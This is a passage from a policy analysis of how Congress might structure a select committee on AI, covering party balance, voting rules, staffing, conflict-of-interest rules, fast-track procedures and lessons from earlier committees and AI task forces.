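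The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models.

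An AI committee would want some of those documents too, but for a different purpose. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices and may settle with a company without publishing most of what it found. A committee could examine models that companies use only internally, ask whether existing law covers them, and publish the answer. The committee could also save time by asking the FTC for copies. The law allows the FTC to give Congress confidential material from companies, as long as it notifies those companies.

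A select committee would add least to inquiries about Nvidia. Existing committees can share a witness when their chairs agree, as three House committees did when they arranged to question Huang together on 1 December. It would add most to inquiries about incidents at frontier developers, where the evidence is highly technical and no single committee covers the whole subject. However, the standing committees would keep their subpoena powers and could still send developers separate demands. To prevent that, House leaders could ask the chairs to let the select committee collect the developers' records first and share them under one set of confidentiality rules.

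## Party balance, the chair and voting rules

Other committees would let a select committee collect developers' records for them only if both parties trusted it. Most of the Democrats who want an AI committee have called for a bipartisan one, but none has said what that would require. If Democrats create the committee in 2027, Republicans' influence over it will depend on how many seats they get, who fills those seats and how many votes each decision needs.

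### Counting the votes

Committee seats normally follow each party's share of the chamber. On a 12-member AI committee, that might mean seven Democrats and five Republicans. The alternative is six from each party, with reports requiring either a simple majority or a two-thirds vote of the members.

| Seats and rule | Votes needed | Votes needed from the other party if the chair's party is united | The same, if one of the chair's own members defects |
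|---|---|---|---|
| 7–5, simple majority | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6–6, simple majority | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 6–6, two-thirds | 8 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers apply when all 12 members vote. If the rule counted only those present, the six Democrats could win 6–5 whenever one Republican was away. Even under the two-thirds rule, they could win without Republican votes if three Republicans missed the meeting, because six is two-thirds of nine. The founding resolution should therefore define each threshold as a share of the full membership.

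Proportional seats prevent a minority from stopping the committee's work, but they give the majority little reason to bargain. The atomic energy committee, which limited any party to ten of its 18 seats, had the same weakness. Equal seats prevent a report that only one party supports. But with a simple majority, the chair needs to win over just one member of the other party, and the rest of that party may not feel represented by that member. The two-thirds rule requires broader agreement, but it lets five members block a report, which helps whichever party would prefer Congress to do nothing about AI.

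Equal seats do not guarantee agreement either. LegBranch's *House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress achieves progress on recommendations* mentions two evenly divided joint select committees that failed, one on the deficit in 2011 and a later one on the budget process. A tie-breaking rule can keep a tied committee vote from blocking a bill. When the Senate was split 50–50 in 2021, the parties had equal seats on its committees, and either party's leader could ask the full Senate to take up a bill after a tied committee vote. But a party that expects to win on the floor has less reason to compromise in committee.

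### The Modernization committee, 2019–2022

The House used the strictest rule in the table for the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which studied the House itself. It voted 418–12 in January 2019 for the measure creating the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2020). Six Democrats and six Republicans had a year to recommend improvements to the House's staffing, technology and procedures. The House then extended the committee's term to four years in total. The committee could not receive bills or issue subpoenas.

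Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, chaired the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, and a Republican was vice chair, first Tom Graves of Georgia and then William Timmons of South Carolina. House committees usually give the majority about two-thirds of the staff and budget. Kilmer and Graves instead chose "one staff, one budget", and both had to approve each hire. The committee's *Final Report* (2022) describes other practices meant to encourage cooperation. Members held planning retreats, sat next to someone from the other party at hearings, and often questioned witnesses around a table.

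The committee passed 202 recommendations in batches, usually by voice vote. Agreement was broad, but Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, opposed the last seven recommendations and the final report, according to Roll Call's *Fix Congress committee says farewell but not for long members hope* (2022). She thought bringing the select committee back regularly would be excessive.

The number of recommendations the House has adopted depends on what counts as adoption. In its final report, the committee claimed that 65 percent of its 202 recommendations had been implemented. That figure included 45 implemented in full and 87 in part, according to its website, preserved as *Read the Modernization Committee's Final Report for the 117th Congress*. A successor subcommittee has continued the work. By August 2026 it counted 152 recommendations as closed, but only 71 of those, about 35 percent of the total,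 as fully implemented, according to Roll Call's *‘A forever project’* (2026).

A recommendation can count as "closed" when the House has adopted part of it or another office has started work on it. An earlier total left out 14 recommendations that the subcommittee had closed without implementing, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Update on Closed Recommendations and New Initiatives*. One of them would have paid staff twice a month, which the subcommittee found too expensive and complicated. Another 31 recommendations remained open in August 2026. The Committee on House Administration Democrats' *The Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation Seeks Input on the Future* (2026) says that 18 of those need action from other committees or House leaders.

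Most of the recommendations were about how the House runs as a workplace: staff training and benefits, software, office space, and access for disabled visitors. One made it easier for members to add their names to a bill electronically. SoRelle Gaynor, a former committee staff member, told Roll Call that there was no longer much of a forum for the "big, difficult questions", such as the number of staff and how to reduce polarisation.

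This is a good record for a committee that could only make recommendations, and in March 2020 the House adopted a package of its early proposals 395–13. But the committee dealt with subjects such as the House's software, which don't decide elections. An AI committee with the same rules could probably agree on incident reporting or money for federal testing, though it might reach no agreement on whether to override state laws.

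The successor subcommittee offers some evidence that equal seats can also work for writing bills. It has two members from each party and can mark up legislation. In its first two years it approved two bills that the full House then passed, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024). Both bills were small. One replaced printed volumes of the annotated Constitution with digital versions, and the other concerned the Congressional Research Service's access to data.

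### The January 6 committee, 2021–2022

The parties had much more trouble agreeing on how to investigate the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. That May the House voted 252–175 for an independent commission, with 35 Republicans in favour, according to *Congressman Tim Ryan Votes to Establish a Bipartisan Select Committee*, from Ryan's office. Each party would have chosen half the commissioners, and neither half could have issued a subpoena without some support from the other. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, opposed the plan, and Senate Republicans blocked it.

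Speaker Nancy Pelosi then proposed a select committee that gave Republicans much less power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 503* (2021) had the Speaker appoint all 13 members, five of them "after consultation with the minority leader". The chair could issue subpoenas without a vote or the other party's consent. Only two Republicans, Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, voted to create the committee.

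Pelosi appointed eight members, including Cheney, and McCarthy suggested five more. On 21 July Pelosi accepted three of his choices but refused Jim Banks and Jim Jordan. She cited their statements and actions and the "integrity of the investigation", according to VOA's *Pelosi Rejects 2 Republican Nominees for Capitol Riot Probe* (2021). McCarthy insisted that she accept all five or none, and withdrew them all, according to OPB's *Pelosi bars Trump allies from Jan. 6 probe, GOP may boycott* (2021). Pelosi added Kinzinger a few days later, which gave the committee seven Democrats and two Republicans.

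The dispute barely slowed the committee at first. It held its first hearing six days after Pelosi's refusal and published its final report in December 2022, less than 18 months after the House created it. With no allies of McCarthy on the panel, members rarely argued about what to investigate or which witnesses to call.

But the missing members gave opponents a legal argument. In March 2022 the Republican National Committee sued over a subpoena to Salesforce, a software company, for records about the party's campaign emails. According to PolitiFact, the party objected that the committee had nine members instead of 13, no ranking member (the minority's official leader on a committee) and no Republicans whom McCarthy had recommended. A federal judge rejected the challenge on 1 May. By then the committee had postponed Salesforce's deadline from 9 March to 2 May, according to the U.S. District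 Court for the District of Columbia's *Republican National Committee v. Nancy Pelosi et al* (2022). The party appealed, and in September the committee dropped the subpoena.

The committee also failed to persuade most Republicans that it was fair. In early 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 45 percent of Americans were at least somewhat confident that the investigation was fair and reasonable, while 54 percent were not. That June, after the main public hearings had begun, The Washington Times (2022) reported a poll in which 85 percent of Democrats but only 31 percent of Republicans called the investigation fair and impartial.

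The argument has continued for years. The White House's *January 6* (2026) blames "Deep State entrapment" for the events of that day. House Republicans have twice investigated the committee. In *Special Video*, Kinzinger (2026) said both inquiries had produced nothing, though he is not a neutral judge. The Justice Department tried to prosecute a witness, the former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson, over her testimony, but a grand jury refused to indict her, as Carter (2026) reported in October in *Grand jury declines to indict ex-Trump aide Cassidy Hutchinson*.

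Many Republicans would have rejected the findings whoever sat on the committee, since most had opposed even the evenly divided commission. Still, members chosen by McCarthy could have seen the evidence, challenged witnesses and published a dissent. Trump later said it was foolish to have no such members. The main law that followed, on how Congress counts electoral votes, came largely from a separate bipartisan group of senators. A one-sided committee can gather evidence quickly but may need others to turn it into law.

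### Who chooses the members

The founding resolution could give the minority leader one of three degrees of control over the minority's seats. The Speaker could consult the leader, as in 2021, or appoint the people the leader recommends, as Pelosi did for the Modernization committee. The leader would have the most control if the resolution let him or her appoint members directly.

Direct appointment would stop Democrats from choosing which Republicans they face. But the Republican leader might choose members who want the committee to fail, or who have a personal stake in what it finds. That concern can be reasonable, since the January 6 committee later subpoenaed Jordan as a witness. The best solution is probably for the resolution to set eligibility limits that apply to both parties. If a nominee was ineligible, the leader who chose that nominee would pick the replacement.

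Equal seats also make a boycott more powerful. If all six Republicans withdrew from a committee with a two-thirds rule, the six remaining Democrats could not issue a report. The resolution could prevent this by not counting any seat that a leader had left empty for more than, say, 30 days, so that a party would lose influence by staying away.

### Sharing the chair, the staff and the subpoenas

A committee's second-ranking leader can be a ranking member or a vice chair from the minority. A ranking member leads the minority, usually with separate staff, and can attack the chair's plans in public. A vice chair is supposed to help run the committee. This can keep an investigation from becoming a partisan contest, but the minority may lose its most effective critic.

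A vice chair's powers matter more than the title. The January 6 committee's chair, Bennie Thompson, made Liz Cheney vice chair, and her influence depended on his willingness to share authority. The resolution creating an AI committee could instead list the decisions that the chair and vice chair must both approve, such as hiring a staff director or setting the hearing schedule. The list should be short, because either of them could cause delays by withholding approval.

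Shared staff would be especially useful for an AI committee because engineers are hard to hire. If it employed ten and divided them in the usual way, Republicans would get about three, too few to check the work of the other seven. A single technical team could examine a company's test records once and brief everyone. But a member who distrusted the team would have nobody else to ask. Each party should probably keep a couple of its own lawyers and policy staff, while the engineers and most of the budget serve the whole committee.

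Subpoenas need a lower threshold than the final report. If two-thirds of the members had to approve each one, a minority could shield a company from questions before anyone had seen its records. If the chair could act alone, as Thompson could, the committee would move faster but might use subpoenas against one party's donors or critics. The chair and vice chair could approve most subpoenas together, and the full committee would vote within three days if they disagreed. On a 6–6 committee, the chair would need one vote from the other party to overrule the vice chair.

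A report is different because its value depends partly on who signs it. The two-thirds rule is reasonable for recommendations, but it should not let five members block publication of the evidence. The resolution could require the committee to publish a factual account of its findings, with any member's objections attached, even if it could not agree on recommendations.

### Seats for the existing committees

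The Modernization committee had to include two members of the House Administration Committee and two members of the Rules Committee, which would handle many of its recommendations. By 2022 its members included Zoe Lofgren, the chair of House Administration, and Rodney Davis, that committee's senior Republican. They could learn about a proposal early and object before it was finished. Two other seats went to newly elected members, who had less reason to defend the old procedures.

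An AI committee could reserve seats for members of Energy and Commerce and of Science in the same way. This would keep it from writing a plan that those committees refuse to consider. If the committees' chairs took the seats, they would bring more influence but have less time and more jurisdiction to protect. One member from each party on each committee would fill only four of the 12 seats. The House could also exempt the new committee from its limits on how many committees a member may join, as it did in 2019, so that nobody would have to give up a better-known assignment.

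### Where the parties stand on AI

The two parties' leaders disagree more about AI than many of their members do. Speaker Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported, while Schumer has promised a comprehensive law. But Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas has joined Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill that would require AI companies to include a "kill switch" that a person can operate.

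The same mixture was visible at a House subcommittee discussion in April 2026, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's use of AI in factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, hoped AI would help cure diseases but had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

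Both parties are divided over particular policies:

- **Preemption.** Trump and Ted Cruz want to limit state AI laws. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, both Republican senators, opposed the ten-year ban that the Senate removed from the 2025 budget bill, as did many Republican governors. Among Democrats, Lori Trahan accepts some preemption in the FRONTIER Act in return for national safety rules. Ed Markey fought the 2025 ban and wanted to protect states' authority.
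- **Liability.** Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a 2025 bill that would let people sue developers over harm from defective AI products. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models worked. Van Hollen wants developers to be liable, but in 2024 Pelosi, Lofgren and several other California Democrats opposed a state bill that would have let the attorney general sue over AI disasters.
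- **Pauses.** Slotkin's proposed pause goes well beyond the limits on self-improvement that Van Hollen and Hickenlooper have raised, and Trahan's bill would regulate development without pausing it. Among Republicans, Waltz was torn about a slowdown in 2023.

These divisions make the choice of members as important as the number of seats. Six Republicans who agreed with Hawley would write a very different report from six who agreed with Cruz. A two-thirds rule requires two votes from the other party, which look realistic for testing frontier models or reporting accidents but would be much harder to find for a pause.

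Sponsors also disagree about how openly to treat the committee as a party project. Most stress bipartisanship, but Senator Hickenlooper's office, in its letter, presents the committee partly as a way for Democrats to win Americans' trust and calls the time before the next presidential election a "two-year audition" for the party. Giving the parties equal seats and a shared staff would do more to ease Republicans' doubts than further promises of bipartisanship.

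### Campaign money and shareholdings

AI companies and safety groups are trying to influence who serves in Congress. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups work with candidates of both parties, so giving the parties equal seats on the committee would not balance the groups' influence.

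Disclosure is a better rule than excluding every member who has benefited from this money. Groups of this kind can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate, so a member may receive help without asking for it. Under a ban, a group could disqualify a member it disliked by paying for a few friendly advertisements. Before the House filled the seats, each nominee could list donations from AI companies and their executives, along with any large spending by outside groups for or against the nominee. The list should include spending by safety groups, since they also want particular laws.

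Shares are easier to deal with because a member can sell them, but they are also a more direct problem. Someone on the committee might learn from confidential records that a developer had found a serious fault, and trade before the public knew. Federal law already applies insider trading rules to members and makes them report most share trades within 45 days. But the price may have moved by then, and it is hard to prove why someone sold.

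Existing ethics rules leave much to a member's judgement. Point of Order's *Is the January 6 Committee Improperly Constituted* (2022), a post on a congressional law blog, cites House guidance that committee work affecting a member's own finances "requires added circumspection". It also suggests that the House could deny someone a seat because of a personal conflict of interest. The Senate Armed Services Committee has long required its staff, but not senators, to sell shares in defence contractors.

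An AI committee should apply one rule to its members and staff. The rule could require them and their spouses to sell any individual shares in AI developers, chipmakers and data centre companies before they see confidential records. It should allow broad index funds, since almost any fund that tracks the US stock market now includes Nvidia and Microsoft. Some knowledgeable members might decline to serve on those terms, but the committee needs only 12 of the House's 435 members.

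## From the committee's report to a law

A bill from a committee that both parties trust can still stall before a floor vote, as the House Science Committee's AI bills did in 2026. A select committee's bill would also need floor time, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

Congress sometimes prepares for this by adopting an expedited procedure, or "fast track", which guarantees a future proposal a vote by a deadline. It has done this for trade agreements and military base closings. But a guaranteed vote did not help three joint select committees, one in 2011 and two in 2018, because they never agreed on a bill.

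### How an expedited procedure works

A complete procedure deals with each point at which a bill can stall. The table shows the terms that the *Budget Control Act of 2011* set for a bill to reduce the federal deficit.

| Where a bill can stall | Usual remedy | Terms in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces it | A party leader must do so | The next day each chamber met |
| A committee chair ignores it | The committee can lose the bill if it misses a deadline | 9 December, with no changes to the text |
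| Leaders do not schedule it | Other members can ask the chamber to take it up | Any senator could do so after two days |
| Senators filibuster it | A limit on debate | 30 hours in the Senate, two in the House |
| Members amend it | A ban on amendments | No amendments in either chamber |
| The chambers pass separate bills | The second chamber votes on the first one's bill | The same, with an exception for tax bills |
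| The final vote slips | A fixed date | 23 December |

Leaving out one of these parts can defeat the purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* describes two trade bills from the late 1990s that would have limited floor debate on certain resolutions, but only if a committee reported them. The committees could still have blocked a resolution by ignoring it, and they probably wrote the bills that way on purpose.

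The ban on amendments is the hardest part for members to accept. It keeps the House and Senate from passing different texts that they might never reconcile. But a member who found a serious mistake in an AI bill, such as a definition that missed a dangerous kind of model, could only vote for the flawed bill or against all of it.

None of the provisions in the table strictly needs a statute. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and a fast track written into law has no more force than any other chamber rule. The House can set one aside by adopting a resolution from its Rules Committee, and the Senate can do so by unanimous consent. In 2005, for example, the House decided that only the majority leader or the leader's designee could call for a vote to reject base closings, although the law let any member do so (Congressional Research Service, *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures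 Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure*, 2015). Congress does need a statute to bind anyone outside Congress, for instance to make an agency carry out a plan or to cut spending automatically if a deadline passes.

A House majority could therefore adopt a fast track for its own votes on an AI bill in January 2027. A Senate fast track would be much harder to pass, because senators can filibuster a resolution that limits later filibusters. Democrats would need 60 votes for the procedure before anyone had seen the bill. Republicans might agree if they had an equal say in writing the bill, as both parties did in 2011.

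### The deficit committee of 2011

In the summer of 2011 the government was close to its legal borrowing limit, and House Republicans wanted spending cuts in return for raising it. The law that ended the dispute created the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction and gave it a goal of saving $1.5 trillion over ten years. It also set a timetable:

1. President Obama signed the law on 2 August. The leaders of both parties in each chamber then had 14 days to appoint three members each, for a total of 12.
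2. The committee had to meet within 45 days. The standing committees could send it suggestions until 14 October.
3. It had to vote on a bill by 23 November. Approval took seven votes, so a united party needed just one member of the other.
4. If the bill passed, the committee had to deliver it to congressional leaders by 2 December, and both chambers had to vote by 23 December. The Senate could pass it by simple majority.
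5. Unless Congress enacted savings of more than $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, split evenly between defence and other programmes.

The committee gave up on 21 November without a bill that a majority could support, according to Budget Counsel's *Joint Committees of Congress*. That day was effectively its last chance, because members had to receive official cost estimates at least 48 hours before voting. Republicans had resisted large tax increases, and Democrats would not accept large cuts to benefit programmes without them.

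The automatic cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that both parties would prefer a deal. But when the committee failed, the cuts were more than 13 months away, with a presidential election in between, so members could hope that a later Congress would soften them. Congress postponed the start by two months, then eased the spending limits several times.

A penalty for missing the deadline would be even harder to design for an AI committee. Both parties disliked the automatic cuts in 2011, though for different reasons. But a member who wants no federal AI law loses nothing if an AI committee misses its deadline. Congress could give that member a reason to negotiate by making strict safety rules take effect unless it passed something better, but it would have to pass the strict rules first.

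### The budget and pension committees of 2018

A budget deal that President Trump signed on 9 February 2018 created two more joint select committees. One was to improve how Congress writes the federal budget, and the other was to rescue failing multiemployer pension plans, which cover workers at many companies. Each committee had 16 members, four chosen by each party leader, and had until 30 November to vote.

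The budget committee's rules required more agreement than those of 2011, and its fast track was much weaker. A proposal needed support from five of the eight members from each party. The Senate then had to vote on whether to take up the bill, but taking it up required 60 votes, and senators could amend or filibuster it afterwards. The House had no special procedure for the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Joint Select Committee on Budget and Appropriations Process Reform*. Members who compromised in committee therefore had no assurance that their agreement would survive on the floor.

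The committee first met on 7 March, held hearings from April to July and began its markup in mid-November. Its main proposal was for Congress to adopt a budget plan every two years instead of every year. On 29 November seven members voted for the package, five voted against it and four voted "present", taking no side. The AAMC, an association of medical schools, noted that the package had needed ten votes.

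The package failed because it lacked Democratic votes. Republicans supplied the five votes required of them, but only two Democrats voted yes, according to the roll call published by the U.S. Congress. One was Derek Kilmer, who later chaired the Modernization committee. Nita Lowey, the Democratic co-chair and one of the package's main authors, led the effort to defeat it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. David Perdue, a Georgia Republican who voted no, complained that party leaders had "gamed" the committee.

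Some members opposed the package because it did too little. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the changes would not "move the needle" on the problems the committee was meant to solve, according to Federal News Network. An AI committee could have the same trouble, because a bill modest enough to win five votes from each party might lose members who wanted strong safety rules and thought a weak law would reduce the pressure on Congress to do more.

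The pension committee missed its November deadline and dissolved at the end of the year without a vote, a report or a bill. *Multiemployer Pension Reform (including the Joint Select Committee)*, by NCCMP, a group that represents such plans, says the committee started with a few plans close to failure but expanded its work to issues affecting all multiemployer plans. The wider scope may have made agreement harder, which is a reason to give an AI committee a narrow task.

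Congress did help the failing plans in March 2021, more than two years after the committee dissolved. By then Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, and they put the money in a budget bill that could pass without Republican votes.

### Why the base closings went ahead

Military bases bring jobs to a district, so its representative has reason to oppose closing one, even when the country has more bases than it needs. From 1988, Congress assigned the problem to independent commissions, each of which reviewed the Defense Department's suggestions and produced a single list of bases to close. If the president accepted the list, it went to Congress, which had 45 days, not counting long recesses, to reject it. If Congress did not reject it, the department had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

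The list of base closures took effect if Congress did nothing. To stop it, opponents had to pass a resolution through both chambers, and the president, who had just approved the list, would probably veto the resolution. They would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Members had to accept or reject the whole list, so they could not trade votes to save individual bases. A representative whose local base was on the list could vote to reject it, tell voters so, and still expect the base to close.

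In April 1989 the House defeated a resolution to reject the first list by 381 votes to 43. All five lists, the last in 2005, took effect, and they covered more than 100 closures and other changes to bases. If Congress did nothing, the commission's own plan for the bases took effect, whereas the deficit committee's law triggered a set of cuts nobody wanted.

Congress could not give an AI committee the power it gave the base-closing commission. Under *INS v. Chadha*, a few members of Congress cannot make decisions that bind people outside Congress, so the plan would have to come from an agency or an outside commission. Congress would first have to pass a law saying what that body could decide. Base closings suited this arrangement because most members already agreed that some bases should close and mainly disagreed about which ones. Members still disagree about whether AI should have strict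 rules.

The method would be more useful for keeping an AI law up to date. For example, Congress could let an agency lower the computing threshold in a law like the FRONTIER Act. The change would take effect unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. Ordinary federal regulations already work in much the same way. Members may be wary of anything stronger. The Pentagon last asked for another round of base closings in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, and Congress has not approved one since 2005.

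### A timeline from January 2027

The estimates below start on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets. The ordinary columns describe a House select committee that can report a bill, which then goes through the Senate in the usual way. The expedited columns describe a joint committee whose bill gets a fast track in both chambers. The figures are in weeks and are rough judgements based on earlier committees.

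| Stage | Ordinary, low | Ordinary, high | Expedited, low | Expedited, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding the committee and choosing members | 1 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Hiring enough staff to begin | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Hearings | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Drafting and committee vote | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Floor votes in both chambers | 6 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Agreement between the chambers | 2 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **122** | **18** | **67** |
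| **Bill reaches the president** | End of May 2027 | Too late: the Congress ends first | Early May 2027 | Mid-April 2028 |

The low estimate for ordinary procedure is about as fast as the House's space committee in 1958. It assumes that leaders give the committee a nearly finished text, such as Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, and that the Senate is waiting for it. The high estimates for hearings and drafting are close to the time the budget committee needed in 2018. The high estimate for agreement between the chambers is somewhat shorter than the time spent negotiating Carter's energy plan. The expedited floor stages follow the 2011 law, which allowed one month between the committee's deadline and the final votes.

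If everything goes well, a fast track saves only about three weeks, because it saves six weeks later but persuading the Senate to adopt it takes three extra weeks. Its main benefit is protection against a very long delay. On the high estimates, it saves more than a year, and the ordinary bill would die when the Congress ended in January 2029. Even so, 67 weeks is long enough for quarterly sales of AI computing power to triple at the pace Epoch AI measured.

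The table also assumes that the committee agrees on a bill. All three joint select committees failed to do so, so even the high estimates are optimistic. A deadline can help members who are close to a deal, but the deadlines in 2011 and 2018 mostly showed that members were not close to one.

An AI committee could not finish in time for Senate Democrats' plan for their first 100 days, which end in mid-April 2027. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) describes the plan as bipartisan work on health care, tariffs and other issues. If Schumer wanted an AI law among those early bills, he would have to use existing text.

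With the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline, the regulations for a bill signed at the end of May 2027 would not be due until late November.

### Sixty votes and a signature

NBC News expects Democrats to have about 259 seats in the House. They will have 56 in the Senate, so they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and one more for every Democrat who opposes the bill. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Binder, who thinks a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, since few senators are in the political centre.

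A bill like that might lose Democratic support. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found that in June the party was split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. Democrats such as Ed Markey oppose the limits on state laws that could win over some Republicans.

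Democrats could weaken the filibuster by themselves, because a simple majority can set a new precedent for how the Senate applies its rules. But Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that they disagree about doing so, and Schumer has not committed himself. Senators Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed a milder change that would cut debate after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12, saving an AI bill at most 36 hours over two such votes. Their plan would also let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, which could help an AI bill much more. The plan needs 67 votes, however, and its sponsors want the Senate to act before Daines retires in January.

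Even without a filibuster, Trump could veto an AI bill until his term ends in January 2029. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him. A fast track cannot change the number of votes needed, and the 2011 law could only limit Senate debate on a vetoed bill to one hour.

Trump's position leaves some room for a narrow bill. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might sign a bill that combined testing for security risks with limits on state laws, which he has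 long wanted. He would be much less likely to sign a pause or broad legal liability for developers.

Some Democrats may prefer a veto to a compromise. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Newsweek that he expected Democrats to pass some popular bills they knew Trump would reject, to show voters what they would do after 2028. A vetoed AI bill could influence the next election, but it would not make any model safer in the meantime.

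### Routes that need no new committee

The annual defence bill is probably the best alternative. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members attach unrelated measures because they know it will become law. Trump vetoed the defence bill that contained the National AI Initiative Act, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. A bill about AI alone would be unlikely to get such margins.

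The defence bill also has a predictable schedule. The Armed Services committees usually write their versions in spring or early summer, and Congress finishes in December. AI provisions that both parties accepted by the autumn of 2027 could become law that year, sooner than under the high expedited estimate. But negotiators drop items that might endanger the whole bill, as they did in 2025 with the limits on state AI laws. The defence bill is therefore better suited to safety testing of military AI, or a permanent legal basis for CAISI, than to a disputed licensing system.

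Annual spending bills could give CAISI more money and staff, but only for a year at a time. A budget reconciliation bill, the kind Democrats used for the pension plans, needs just 51 votes in the Senate. But it must deal with taxes and spending, so it could fund AI testing more easily than it could require companies to do any. The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate overturn a recent agency regulation by simple majority. Congress could use it to remove an AI rule but not to write a new one. All of these measures need the president's signature or a veto override.

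## Task forces, commissions and a technology office as alternatives

A select committee is one way to work out what an AI bill should say. Since 2018 Congress has tried private forums, a task force and an expert commission on AI, and it once had its own office of scientists and engineers. Some people would rather repeat or revive one of these than create a new committee.

### The Senate forums and their roadmap

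Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation in June 2023. He worked with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group needed no resolution or vote, because a leader can invite anyone to a meeting. It held three closed briefings for senators that summer and nine AI Insight Forums that autumn. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that more than 150 experts took part in the forums.

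The guests at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and "every single person raised their hand" (Fortune, 2024). The question was too general for the answer to help in writing a bill.

The four senators published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, eleven months after Schumer's announcement. It left the legislation to the standing committees, and Schumer urged their chairs to report bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. The Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out, but none became law. Miller and Hendrix (2024) reported in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that the reaction outside the industry was mostly negative.

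The forums were also meant to teach senators about the technology. Rounds told Bloomberg Government that he wanted his colleagues to be comfortable enough with AI that "it's not a boogeyman" (*AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*). The forums may have achieved that, but senators who understand AI better can still disagree about how to regulate it.

### The House task force

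The House created a more formal body on 20 February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries each appointed 12 members to a task force, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. It delivered its report on 17 December, less than ten months later. According to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, the report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, and all 24 members supported them.

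The task force wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own industries and Congress to act in small steps. These principles probably made agreement easier, since neither took power from the standing committees. The task force also left some difficult subjects for later. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* lists export controls, election integrity and law enforcement among the issues the task force did not fully explore.

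Only one of the 89 recommendations has clearly become law. The task force wanted victims of harmful AI fakes to have the tools to respond, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 gave some of them a way to get intimate images removed. The act's sponsors had introduced it six months before the task force reported, so the report contributed little to its passage. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm last updated in June, lists no other enacted law, but it is selective, and parts of other recommendations may have passed in defence bills. Many of the other recommendations asked Congress only to study or monitor something, which does not require a law.

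The 14 bills that every task force member endorsed are a better test. Some got through committee in 2024, but none reached a House vote. In late May 2025, task force member Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, put this down to "strange but real reasons", according to Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). By then sponsors had reintroduced all the bills, but no committee had taken them up. A year later, none of the 14 was among the enacted laws on Steptoe's list.

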